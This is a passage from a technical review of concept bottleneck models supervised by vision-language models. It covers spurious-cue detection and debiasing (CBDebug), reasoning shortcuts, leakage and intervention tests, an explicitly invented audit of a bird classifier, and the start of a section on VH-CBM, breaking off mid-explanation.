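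Some associations are harder to anticipate. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for them without a list of suspects. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and attributes from the captions. The VLM then ranks the images for a query such as "person". For each object or attribute e, the method calculates

Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

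When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "good", the VLM AIMv2 favoured smiling ones. For "person", smiling was 12 percentage points more common among AIMv2's top images than in the whole collection, but 9 points less common among those of one version of CLIP. Switching VLMs may therefore replace one bias with another. In a second collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare had the same direction as in the first.

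The captions also contain errors. If the captioning model mentions e in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that do not, the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true difference. Parent and colleagues conclude that the direction is right as long as α is larger than β. This assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest, which may not be true if the captioning model shares the VLM's biases.

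Parent and colleagues did not train CBMs, but a bias in the VLM's ranking can pass directly to a CBM. Label-free CBM trains its concept layer to reproduce CLIP's scores, including any effect of smiling on them. This can happen even if smiling is unrelated to the class in the designer's own images, so balancing those images does not remove a bias that comes from the VLM.

### Flagging concepts and retraining

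Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, deletes the concepts that a person or a language model considers spurious and then retrains the model to rely less on them. They tested it on four datasets, including a version of CelebA in which gender is the spurious cue rather than the class to predict.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Who flagged the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | users and GPT-3.5 |
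| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoor or outdoor scene | users and GPT-3.5 |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | GPT-3.5 |
| ISIC | benign or malignant skin lesion | rulers, ink marks, gel bubbles and others | GPT-3.5 |

The users were six computer science graduate students. For the post-hoc CBM, they read the list of the model's learned concepts and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the task. GPT-3.5 judged each concept by a written rule, which defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the class because of dataset bias.

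Two students examined each trained model, and their agreement on what was spurious averaged only 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift. Some concepts are ambiguous. For example, "tree-clinging-like body", which the model used to recognise landbirds, describes the bird but also suggests a tree behind it.

After deleting the flagged concepts, CBDebug retrains the model in three steps:

1. It records how strongly each training image scores on the flagged concepts, such as "lake".
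2. It makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between these scores and the class. A classifier then learns to distinguish the copy from the original. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η).
3. It blends some images, mostly those with low weights, with a picture of a flagged concept and keeps their class labels. For example, it may add a faint picture of bamboo to a waterbird on water.

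Suppose there are 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, and 95 of each are on the matching background.

| Image | Number in the data | Expected number after shuffling | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 95 | 50 | 0.53 | 50 |
| waterbird on land | 5 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| landbird on water | 5 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| landbird on land | 95 | 50 | 0.53 | 50 |

With these weights, the background no longer predicts the class. But ten images now count as much as the other 190, which can make training unstable. Blending is meant to reduce this problem.

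In the post-hoc CBM, CBDebug retrains only the final layer, so the concept scores don't change. A "hooked beak" score that responds to water will still do so, but the final layer should rely on it less if it was useful mainly because of the water. This can work even though no user would flag "hooked beak", because the training weights depend on which images show water. The user must still flag at least one concept that tracks the water.

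### Worst-group accuracy before and after

Average accuracy can be high even when a model relies on a spurious cue, because the cue may predict the correct class in most test images. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the model does worst. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the post-hoc CBM.

| Dataset and source of flags | Original model | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
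|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, users | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| MetaShift, users | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| CelebA, GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

ISIC has too many combinations of cues for this measure, so Enouen and Galhotra reported the area under the ROC curve. It rose from 0.39 to 0.58, which is only slightly better than chance.

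Deleting concepts without retraining lowered worst-group accuracy in every row. Enouen and Galhotra write that deletion may fail because the remaining concepts still contain information about the cue, as "hooked beak" does in the example above, or because the model relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it cannot classify well without them. The post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30 concepts. PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches, used 100 to 200, and deletion improved its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 74.4%. CBDebug raised it to 79.4%.

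Deletion can also skew predictions toward one class. On CelebA, it reduced average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%. There are only two hair classes and most people in the dataset are not blond, so the edited model may have classified nearly everyone as blond. A low score after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the cue is still present in other concepts.

Ordinary retraining restores the balance but lets the model use the same cue again through other concepts. After users removed the background concepts from the Waterbirds model, ordinary retraining introduced "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. With CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described birds.

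These names do not prove that the concepts are accurate. For waterbirds, they included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", although gulls and albatrosses do not have orange wings. This fits Selvaraj and colleagues' finding that CLIP often attributes one colour to several body parts. The higher worst-group accuracy shows only that the model depends less on the background.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. With user feedback on Waterbirds, CBDebug's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting without blending did slightly better than the full method on Waterbirds and CelebA but worse on MetaShift and ISIC. CBDebug reduced average accuracy on CelebA by about 8 points.

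### Removing a cue without retraining

Kazmierczak and colleagues report that deletion alone can work with a different final layer. Their layer first combines the CLIP scores into a few groups, then predicts the class from them. Each combination is a weighted sum of the individual scores and the minimum and maximum of each pair of scores, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. To delete a concept, the method sets every weight that involves it to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1 again.

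On standard tests with spurious cues, including Waterbirds and CelebA, this method performed about as well as methods that need retraining or labels for the cue. The rescaling keeps the combined scores in their usual range after a deletion, which may help. However, the method does not change the CLIP scores, so deleting "lake" would not remove the effect of water on the score for "hooked beak".

Both methods need someone to recognise the spurious concept by its name. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for spurious directions in a trained network's features that doesn't need labels for the cue. The search still needs images with class labels, including some that the network misclassifies.

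For a class such as "waterbird", the method collects patches from images that the network assigned to the class. It then breaks the patches' features into about ten directions that can only be added together. Each direction tends to represent a recognisable pattern, such as feathers or waves.

Next, the method takes each misclassified image and shifts its features slightly towards the correct answer. A waterbird that the network missed already has the features of a waterbird, so Vitry and colleagues expect the shift to add what it lacks, which is water in the background. If the network mistook a landbird for a waterbird, the shift should remove the water. The score of direction k is

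S(k) = ½ × (rate of k being added to missed waterbirds + rate of k being removed from false waterbirds)

where each rate is a net figure that subtracts changes in the opposite direction. On Waterbirds, for directions that scored above 0.55, background made up more than 80% of the best-matching patches on average. When Vitry and colleagues suppressed the top-ranked directions in the trained network, its accuracy on the worst group rose by as much as 17.9 points for Waterbirds and 10.4 points for CelebA. The match with the known cue was much weaker on CelebA, where no direction correlated with gender above 0.4.

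A genuine feature could also get a high score if it is often hidden. If most waterbirds show webbed feet, the network may fail to recognize those whose feet are under water, and the shift would add webbed feet. Someone therefore has to look at the patches before suppressing a direction. Vitry and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, not CBMs. The method could in principle examine a CBM's backbone for a cue missing from its concept vocabulary, but suppressing that cue would change several concept scores at once.

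### Right classes from reversed concepts

Reasoning shortcuts come from a different source. They first attracted attention in neuro-symbolic models, which use a neural network to recognise concepts and a logical rule to derive the class from them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed them systematically in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In a typical example, a driving model with the rule that a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights could confuse the two and still stop every time. In an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the same confusion could lead the model to drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

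A smaller example shows why training cannot prevent this. Suppose an image belongs to class 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present and to class 0 otherwise (y = c1 XOR c2). The final layer is fixed to this rule, and the concept extractor learns only from class labels.

| True c1, c2 | Class | Predicted c1, c2 with both reversed | Class from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
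| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

An extractor that reverses both concepts still predicts every class correctly, even though all its concept predictions are wrong. Adding more images does not help, because all four combinations of concept values already occur. Marconato and Teso (2023) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that such solutions are optima of the loss, so training does not favor the correct concepts.

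Other wrong concepts also lead to the right class. The extractor could map each of the four true combinations to any of four predicted ones, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. For each true combination, two predicted ones lead to the right class, so 2⁴ = 16 assignments classify perfectly, but only one of them is correct. In one of the 15 wrong assignments, c1 always equals the class and c2 is always 0, which makes c1 a class detector.

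### When the final layer also learns

In a CBM, the final layer is usually learned too, which allows even more ways for the concepts to be wrong. If the extractor reverses only c1, the XOR rule gets every class wrong, but a final layer that can learn any rule will learn the opposite one, predicting class 1 when the two concepts are equal, and will always be right. (A linear final layer cannot represent either rule with only these two concepts.) The extractor now only has to give different predicted concepts to images of different classes, and 84 of the 256 assignments do this.

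Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call such failures joint reasoning shortcuts. A model has one if it fits the class labels perfectly but lacks the "intended semantics". The intended semantics require each learned concept to correspond to exactly one true concept, though the order and values may differ. The final layer must undo these differences and apply the correct rule.

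By this definition, 8 of the 84 assignments are acceptable, since the two concepts can come in either order and either, both or neither can be reversed. The other 76 are joint reasoning shortcuts. Reversing c1 alone is not a shortcut if the final layer undoes it, and neither is reversing both concepts. The definition makes sense for the models that Bortolotti and colleagues study, whose concepts have no names until someone matches them with true concepts after training. It is too lenient for a VLM-supervised CBM, where a "black wing" score that is high for every wing except black ones is wrong whatever the final layer does.

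### Conditions that exclude joint shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that training on class labels is sometimes enough. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each image determines its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the class.
- The final layer does not become more confident when the extractor is undecided between concepts that lead to different classes.

Under these assumptions, the first step is to check only for deterministic shortcuts, which always map a given combination of true concepts to the same predicted combination. If the task allows no such shortcuts, then whenever a model fits the class labels perfectly, its concepts have their intended meanings.

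Adding two handwritten digits is one such task, provided that the same network reads each digit separately. If the network gave 3 and 5 the same concept value, it could not distinguish the pair 3 and 3, which sums to 6, from the pair 5 and 5, which sums to 10. A model that predicts every sum correctly therefore has to distinguish all ten digits.

Predicting only whether the sum is odd or even removes this protection, because two equal digits always have an even sum. The network then needs just two concept values, one for odd digits and one for even. With digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted about 60 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 110,000 if the model learns it. Most of the 110,000 differ only in how the final layer would treat concept values it never receives. Without these duplicates, the count falls to about 127.

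### Experiments with digits and simple objects

Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM without concept labels on both digit tasks and on Clevr, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. They measured concept accuracy after matching the learned concepts to the true ones as closely as possible. They also tested the learned rule by giving the final layer the true concepts.

| Task | Class F1 | Concept F1 | F1 of the learned rule |
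|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr, three classes | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The model learned the digits almost perfectly when the task ruled out shortcuts. On the other two tasks, it classified well, but its concepts were mostly wrong. It also merged many true concepts into a few values, which suggests that training favours simple solutions. Even a model given the correct rule learned poor concepts, with a concept F1 of only 0.43 on odd and even sums and 0.25 on Clevr.

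The researchers then tried several common remedies. Requiring the model to reconstruct the image and encouraging it to use all concept values did not improve the concepts. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, reduced the merging of concepts but did not make them more accurate.

In another experiment, the training pairs never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could then succeed with a wrong rule that assigns 1 to odd digits and 0 to even digits, then subtracts the second value from the first. This rule correctly gives 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for odd followed by even, but it gives −1 for the missing combination. The table shows the effect of adding concept labels and of training the final layer directly on true concepts and their classes.

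| Added supervision | Class F1 on familiar combinations | Class F1 on the missing combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Final layer only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even a full set of correct concept labels did not lead to the right rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained with concept labels can learn accurate concepts without correctly learning how those concepts determine the class.

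### Wrong labels instead of missing ones

The theory of joint reasoning shortcuts applies only partly to VLM-supervised CBMs. It concerns models that learn their concepts from class labels, whereas Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM train the concept layer on the VLM's output, then freeze that layer while training the final one. Training on class labels therefore cannot reverse the "black wing" score. If the score is reversed, the VLM's labels were probably reversed too. The main risk to the concepts is wrong VLM labels, especially when the errors are systematic.

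Wrong labels can be easier to notice than a reasoning shortcut. In the XOR example, suppose the VLM labels c1 correctly but marks c2 whenever it detects water, which matches the true c2 in 90% of images. If the mismatches are unrelated to c1, the final layer can classify at most 90% of images correctly, because it cannot change the concept scores. A model with a reasoning shortcut would reach 100%. But a real vocabulary has hundreds of concepts, and the final layer can often recover the missing information from other scores, so the drop in accuracy may disappear.

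Class labels can still influence the concepts indirectly. Debole and colleagues chose each model's training settings based on how well it predicted classes, so they would have kept the version that classified better regardless of its concept errors. VLG-CBM also uses the class to decide which concepts the detector looks for. If a designer later trains the whole network on the class labels, the extractor can again learn reversed or merged concepts.

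The theory applies more directly to the final layer, which every VLM-supervised CBM learns from class labels. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the final layer can use either one, whatever the correct rule is. This connects spurious cues to reasoning shortcuts. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, even perfect labels for "hooked beak" and "lake" would not show which concept defines a waterbird. In the real dataset, only the 5% of birds whose background doesn't match their class provide this information, and CBDebug gives those images more weight.

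The theorem cannot guarantee good concepts in most bird or medical models. A photograph may not show a bird's legs and cannot show "a loud caw", so the image does not determine every concept. Automatic vocabularies also rarely contain everything that separates the classes. The theorem treats concepts as discrete values such as yes and no, but the scores in these models are continuous and can leak class information even when each concept is correct.

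## Choosing and combining checks

A VLM-supervised CBM can fail in several ways at once, and a check that catches one failure may miss the others. Checks that are not tied to a particular failure include a vocabulary score, human ratings, simulated corrections and synthetic datasets whose true concepts are known.

### An entropy score for the vocabulary

Tapli and colleagues propose a test that needs neither concept labels nor a trained CBM. It measures whether the VLM connects an image with a few phrases in the vocabulary or with many of them about equally. The calculation has four steps:

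1. Compute the VLM's cosine similarity between the image and every phrase, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation over the training data.
2. Keep the 100 highest scores, c_1 to c_100.
3. Turn them into positive shares that add up to 1: p_j = exp(c_j) / Σₘ exp(c_m)
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares: H = −Σⱼ p_j ln p_j

The "goodness of concepts" score is the average of H over all images, and lower is better. With only four phrases and scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the shares would be 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and H would be 0.92. H is highest when all scores are equal, reaching ln 4 (about 1.39) for four phrases and ln 100 (about 4.61) for 100. A second version of the score averages the similarities over all images of a class before choosing the top 100 phrases.

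Relevant vocabularies had the lowest entropy on all three datasets tested when SAIL was the VLM. The relevant phrases came from GPT-3, except on CUB, where they were the human-written attributes.

| Vocabulary | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant phrases | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman-law terms | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

Raising e to the power of the entropy H gives the number of equally strong phrases that would have that entropy. On ImageNet100, this number is about 39 for the relevant phrases and 90 for the Roman-law terms. On CUB, the numbers are about 74 and 89, so entropy separates the two vocabularies much less clearly. All CUB images show birds, so SAIL may match phrases about wings and bills to nearly all of them.

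The score also depends heavily on the VLM. Tapli and colleagues' figures show a clear separation between the vocabularies only for SAIL, although they report a "clear separation" across all four VLMs they tried. With CLIP, the two vocabularies were practically tied on ImageNet100 (4.479 for relevant phrases and 4.480 for Roman law), and Roman law did better than the bird attributes on CUB (4.422 against 4.456). Roman law also did better on Places365 with CLIP, and on two of the three datasets with another VLM, FLAIR. Tapli and colleagues do warn that no single threshold works for every VLM. The score is of little help for most VLM-supervised CBMs, because they use CLIP.

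Vocabulary size also affects the entropy, even though every calculation uses only the top 100 phrases. Tapli and colleagues report 370 phrases in their CUB vocabulary and 2,500 in their list of random strings. If all scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected entropy would be about 4.42 for the CUB vocabulary and 4.51 for the random strings, because the top 100 of 370 scores cover a wider range than the top 100 of 2,500. With CLIP, the entropies of the two lists differed by 0.09, which vocabulary size alone could explain. Using lists of equal length would make the comparison fairer.

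Tapli and colleagues also tried using the score to clean up a vocabulary. They made a list of three-quarters CUB attributes and one-quarter random strings, then repeatedly removed the phrase whose removal lowered the entropy most. Only 17.9% of the removed phrases were random strings, so the procedure mostly deleted real attributes. Their baseline of removing phrases at random gave 13.7%, although the expected figure is about 25%.

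Even a very low entropy shows only that the VLM's scores are selective, not that they are correct.

### Ratings by people

People can judge concepts for which no dataset has labels. In 2022, Yang and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate LaBo's phrases. For each phrase, workers saw ten pictures of its class and the ten pictures CLIP ranked highest for the phrase, and selected those it described. The share selected from the class pictures is the phrase's factuality, and the share selected from CLIP's top ten is its groundability. Three workers rated each of 100 phrases per dataset.

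| Average over 11 datasets | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| LaBo with randomly selected phrases | 22.8% | 22.5% |

A true phrase can score low on factuality, since a phrase about a bird's open wings does not fit a picture of the bird at rest. The low resolution of the CIFAR images also made some judgements difficult. Low groundability is harder to justify, because on average the workers accepted fewer than two of the ten pictures that CLIP ranked as the best examples of a phrase.

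LaBo's selection rule, which favours phrases that separate the classes, is another change that improved classification but made the concepts worse, in this case by lowering their groundability. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule picks more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images.

*CFM* (2026) takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks image features into many patterns, few of which are active at once. To evaluate each concept, workers looked at its five highest-scoring images, with the relevant regions marked, and rated whether the images had something in common. Separate tasks covered the concept's name and its relation to other concepts.

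*CBX-Bench* (2026) compares whole explanations. In its preference study, people made 2,700 judgements on 900 image comparisons, covering three CBMs and three datasets. The models did not need to share a vocabulary, so the benchmark can compare designs that a test based on concept labels cannot. It also uses multimodal language models as automatic judges, with the human preferences as a reference. This improves on studies that rely only on VLM ratings, such as *PriCBMs*.

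Human preference is weak evidence about what a score measures, because people cannot see whether the model uses the causal relationship they find plausible. In the user study of *Concepts from Representations*, volunteers judged whether an explanation described visible features, whether it fitted the image and whether it had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. They saw only images that the model had classified correctly. If they saw a goldfinch with the explanation "black wing", they would probably agree on all three points, since the bird has a black wing and black wings help to identify goldfinches. They would probably agree even if the score came from the bird's head.

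Such a study would be more informative with randomly chosen images, including misclassified ones. Groundability is a better test in this respect because it starts from the images that score highest on a concept. If the "black wing" score tracked dark foliage, some of those images would show birds without black wings.

An automatic alternative is to measure how similar a concept's highest-scoring images are to each other. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use such a consistency score in *ANYBOTTLE* to evaluate concepts without labels. The score cannot show that a concept's name fits, because pictures of water are similar to each other whatever the concept is called. The researchers choose concepts to match the predictions of an ordinary network, and they warn that if this network relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it.

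### Corrections as evidence

Researchers often judge a CBM by how its task accuracy changes under interventions. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds penalties that limit how much information the concept scores carry. It finds that accuracy rises steadily as more concept groups are corrected, and interprets this as a sign of "minimal leakage". The paper measures leakage separately, but the rise alone would not support that conclusion.

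In a CBM with no path around the bottleneck, once every concept is corrected, the predicted class depends only on the true concept values and the final layer. High accuracy after full correction therefore shows that the final layer can use true values, but not what the predicted scores had measured. With partial corrections, accuracy can rise because fixing wrong concepts helps more than losing hidden class information hurts.

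A fall in accuracy is more informative. Parisini and colleagues describe poor performance after corrections as a sign of leakage with perfect specificity but poor sensitivity. In other words, it never raises a false alarm but often misses leakage. Their intervention score is

S_int = A_ref − A_corr

where A_corr is the model's accuracy with all concepts corrected, and A_ref is the accuracy of a separate final layer trained on the true concepts. If A_ref is 88% and A_corr is 60%, the score is 28 points. The subtraction allows for classes that this type of final layer could not predict well even from true concepts.

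The claim of perfect specificity is less reliable for VLM-supervised CBMs. Their concept scores usually have no fixed range, so the tester must choose a number to represent "present", and a bad choice can lower accuracy even without leakage. Accuracy can also fall because a score never measured its concept. That is a serious fault, but it doesn't necessarily mean the score contains hidden class information.

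*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage without needing corrections, as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If that limit is 70% and the model reaches 85%, at least some predictions must use other information. On CUB with species-level labels, however, the true concepts identify every species, so the limit is 100% and no model can exceed it.

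### Robots with known concepts

Real datasets make it hard to tell why a model failed a test, because the concept labels may be wrong and nobody knows the true rule that maps concepts to classes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, 72 of which used CUB. They built artificial datasets as an alternative.

One dataset contains drawings of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents. A program draws each robot from nine body parts and assigns its type by a fixed rule. For example, round heads, antennae and pointy feet make a Glorp more likely, and knees make it less likely. A model given every feature would be right 99% of the time. The researchers can change the concept list or the labels without changing anything else.

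The training data is deliberately incomplete. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but only six appear in training. Annotators who saw only the training robots might list the six shapes as separate concepts and miss the distinction between pointy and flat. The table shows CBM accuracy before and after researchers corrected all concepts of the robots whose predictions were likely to change. The last three rows use Label-free CBM.

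| Concepts | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those annotators would list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

An ordinary network reached 88%, so the CBM did better only when it had both the right concepts and corrections. With the annotators' list, a robot with a new foot shape has all six foot concepts false, and correcting them cannot show the model whether the foot is pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others. A missing concept can therefore limit a model even when all its listed concepts are correct.

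Corrections made all three automated versions worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no, which removes the detail in the scores without changing any answer. For the concepts labelled by CLIP, rounding lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 points, and using the true answers lowered it by 14.7. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the detail, and the researchers conclude that the model relied on leakage.

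Rounding the concept scores is an easy control to run because it needs no concept labels. However, it cannot show whether accuracy falls because leaked information was removed or because the scale of the scores changed. For Label-free CBM, the rounding used the same 95th and 5th percentiles as Koh and colleagues, so every moderate score becomes extreme. Retraining the final layer on the rounded scores would show how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered.

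Skirzyński and colleagues found the same contrast on two real datasets. One was Derm7pt, which contains images of skin lesions with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. The other was a subset of CUB with 25 species and the original labels for individual photographs.

| Dataset and model | Before corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, human labels | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, Label-free CBM | 69.7% | 68.8% |
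| CUB, human labels | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The CUB figures come from a single run, and the original labels are noisy, which limits what any model can gain from them. Still, the ranking of the two CUB models reverses after corrections, so choosing by accuracy before corrections alone would favor the model that a user cannot correct.

The source of the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the robot concepts correctly, but the expert's answers recovered 42% of the accuracy gain available from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly, while the language model guessed on the knees concept, which needed correcting most often. Average accuracy did not reveal this difference, and it can also fail to reveal consistent errors in VLM labels.

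Small concept errors add up in another dataset, where the task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%.

Skirzyński and colleagues intend their datasets for diagnosing models rather than ranking them, and expect a finding to apply to a real task only if that task shares the same mechanism. The exact losses for automated concepts may differ on real tasks. VLMs have also labelled other computer-drawn images badly, so CLIP may do better on photographs than on small drawings of robots.

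### Near-zero leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts

The robot experiments also show that a good result on one check can mislead. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the two leakage measures of Parisini and colleagues for four designs, using one run per design.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
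| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Until someone makes a correction, the energy-based CBM predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Sinha and Zhang credit this design with reducing leakage. Because the prediction does not use the concept scores, they do not need to carry hidden class information, but they also do not explain the prediction.

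Correcting a concept reveals that the model was ignoring its concepts, because it switches to predicting from them after the first correction. When CLIP labelled the concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. A simpler test would replace all the concept scores with random numbers before any correction. If the predictions stay the same, the model does not use its concepts, and its leakage score is irrelevant.

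### What each check can miss

The table covers these checks together with those for specific failures. "Concept labels" means human labels for at least a sample of images.

| Check | Failure it can detect | Concept labels needed? | How it can be fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | scores that do not match their names | yes | the model infers typical concepts from the species |
| Correlation of label errors with features | consistent VLM errors | yes | the sample contains no images of the kind that cause errors |
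| Random-concept control with few concepts per class | accuracy that does not depend on the vocabulary | no | phrases help to separate classes, but their scores measure something else |
| Entropy score | irrelevant vocabulary | no | a short vocabulary lowers the entropy |
| LEAK and mutual information | hidden class information | yes | the true concepts already identify the class, or the model bypasses its concepts |
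| Disentanglement and impurity | mixed concepts | yes | swapped names get perfect disentanglement, and copied correlations get low impurity |
| Covering parts of the image | scores read from the wrong place | no, but the positions of parts | the score uses the right part but the wrong property |
| Worst-group accuracy | reliance on a known spurious cue | no, but labels for the cue | the model relies on a cue that nobody listed |
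| Human ratings | invisible or implausible concepts | no | the explanation is plausible but was not the reason |
| Correction with true values | a final layer that misuses true concepts | yes | gains from fixing errors hide the loss of leaked information |
| Correction with the model's own answers | reliance on detail in the scores | no | the yes-or-no answers themselves contain class information |

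The checks in the table that work without concept labels cannot show that a score measures the concept it is named after. They can still rule out a model before anyone pays for annotation.

### An audit of an imagined bird classifier

All numbers in this example are invented. A VLM-supervised CBM distinguishes 40 bird species using 200 concepts and has a task accuracy of 90%. An auditor has 500 new photographs, on which the model is also 90% accurate. A birdwatcher labels them for the 20 concepts with the largest weights, judging each photograph separately and noting which parts of the bird are hidden.

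| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy with 200 random phrases | 88% |
| Task accuracy with five concepts per class, real / random phrases | 82% / 51% |
| Task accuracy with the model's own yes-or-no answers for the 20 concepts | 78% |
| Task accuracy with the birdwatcher's answers for the 20 concepts | 94% |
| ROC area for "black wing" | 0.93 |
| Average fall in the "black wing" score for black-winged birds, wing covered / head covered | 0.02 / 0.35 |

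Random phrases do almost as well as the real ones, so we can learn hardly anything about the concepts from the 90% result. But with five concepts per class, the real phrases do much better, so they help to tell the species apart, whether or not their scores are accurate.

The birdwatcher's answers raise accuracy by 4 points, which on its own would suggest sound concepts, but the model's own answers lower it by 12. Both results make sense if removing the detail in the scores lowers accuracy by 12 points and replacing wrong answers with right ones then raises it by 16. The individual predictions support this reading. The birdwatcher's answers fix 42 of the 50 wrong predictions but turn 22 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 20. If the final layer relied only on the concepts, true values should rarely make a correct prediction wrong.

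The auditor then retrains the final layer on the rounded answers, and accuracy rises from 78% to 81%. Scale therefore explains about 3 of the 12 lost points, and the other 9 depend on detail in the scores. Some of that detail may be legitimate, such as how dark a wing is. The auditor can conclude that the model needs more than yes-or-no concepts, but not yet that all 9 points come from leakage.

The results for "black wing" conflict more sharply. An ROC area of 0.93 suggests the concept is accurate, but covering the wing hardly changes the score, while covering the head changes it a lot. The covering patch itself might have distorted the score, or the model might identify the species from the head and predict its usual wing colour. To decide between these explanations, the auditor checks the 30 photographs of birds whose wing colour is unusual for their species, and finds that the model gets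 "black wing" right on only 9 of them.

The ROC area was correct but came mostly from typical birds. The score measures whether the species usually has black wings, so it should not be presented as an observation about the bird in the photograph. The classifier may still be good enough for sorting pictures of common adult birds, where nobody relies on the explanation, but not for a user who wants to check or correct individual birds. The auditor could retrain "black wing" on the birdwatcher's labels, but would then need new photographs, including some of unusual birds, to test whether the concept had improved.

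## What a small number of expert labels changes

Retraining a concept on a few hundred human labels, as the auditor could do for "black wing", is a compromise between full annotation and VLM supervision. If this works for a whole vocabulary, designers can avoid both full annotation and poor concepts. *Concepts Worth Having*, by Debole and colleagues, tests this with VH-CBM (vision-plus-human-guided CBM), which uses a pretrained network for image features but takes concept labels from people.

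### How VH-CBM spreads a few labels

Building a VH-CBM takes four steps:

1. A pretrained network, which stays unchanged, turns every training image into a feature vector. Debole and colleagues tried CLIP's image encoder and DINOv3, a network that learned its features from images without human labels.
2. Experts label the concepts in a small subset of the images.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process learns from these labels to predict the concept from the feature vector.
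4. A linear final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores. This step uses all the training images, which need only class labels.

A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new point from the values of labelled points, with nearby points counting most. It also gives a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is and grows with distance from the labelled points. The influence of one image on another depends on a function of their vectors z and z′:

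K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

The length scale ρ sets how far a label's influence reaches, and α sets the overall size of the scores. Both start at fixed values (ρ = 1.41 and α = 1), and training then adjusts them. Suppose that an expert has labelled only one photograph, which shows a black wing and gets the value 1, and that the default value is 0. With the starting settings and no noise, the predictions are:

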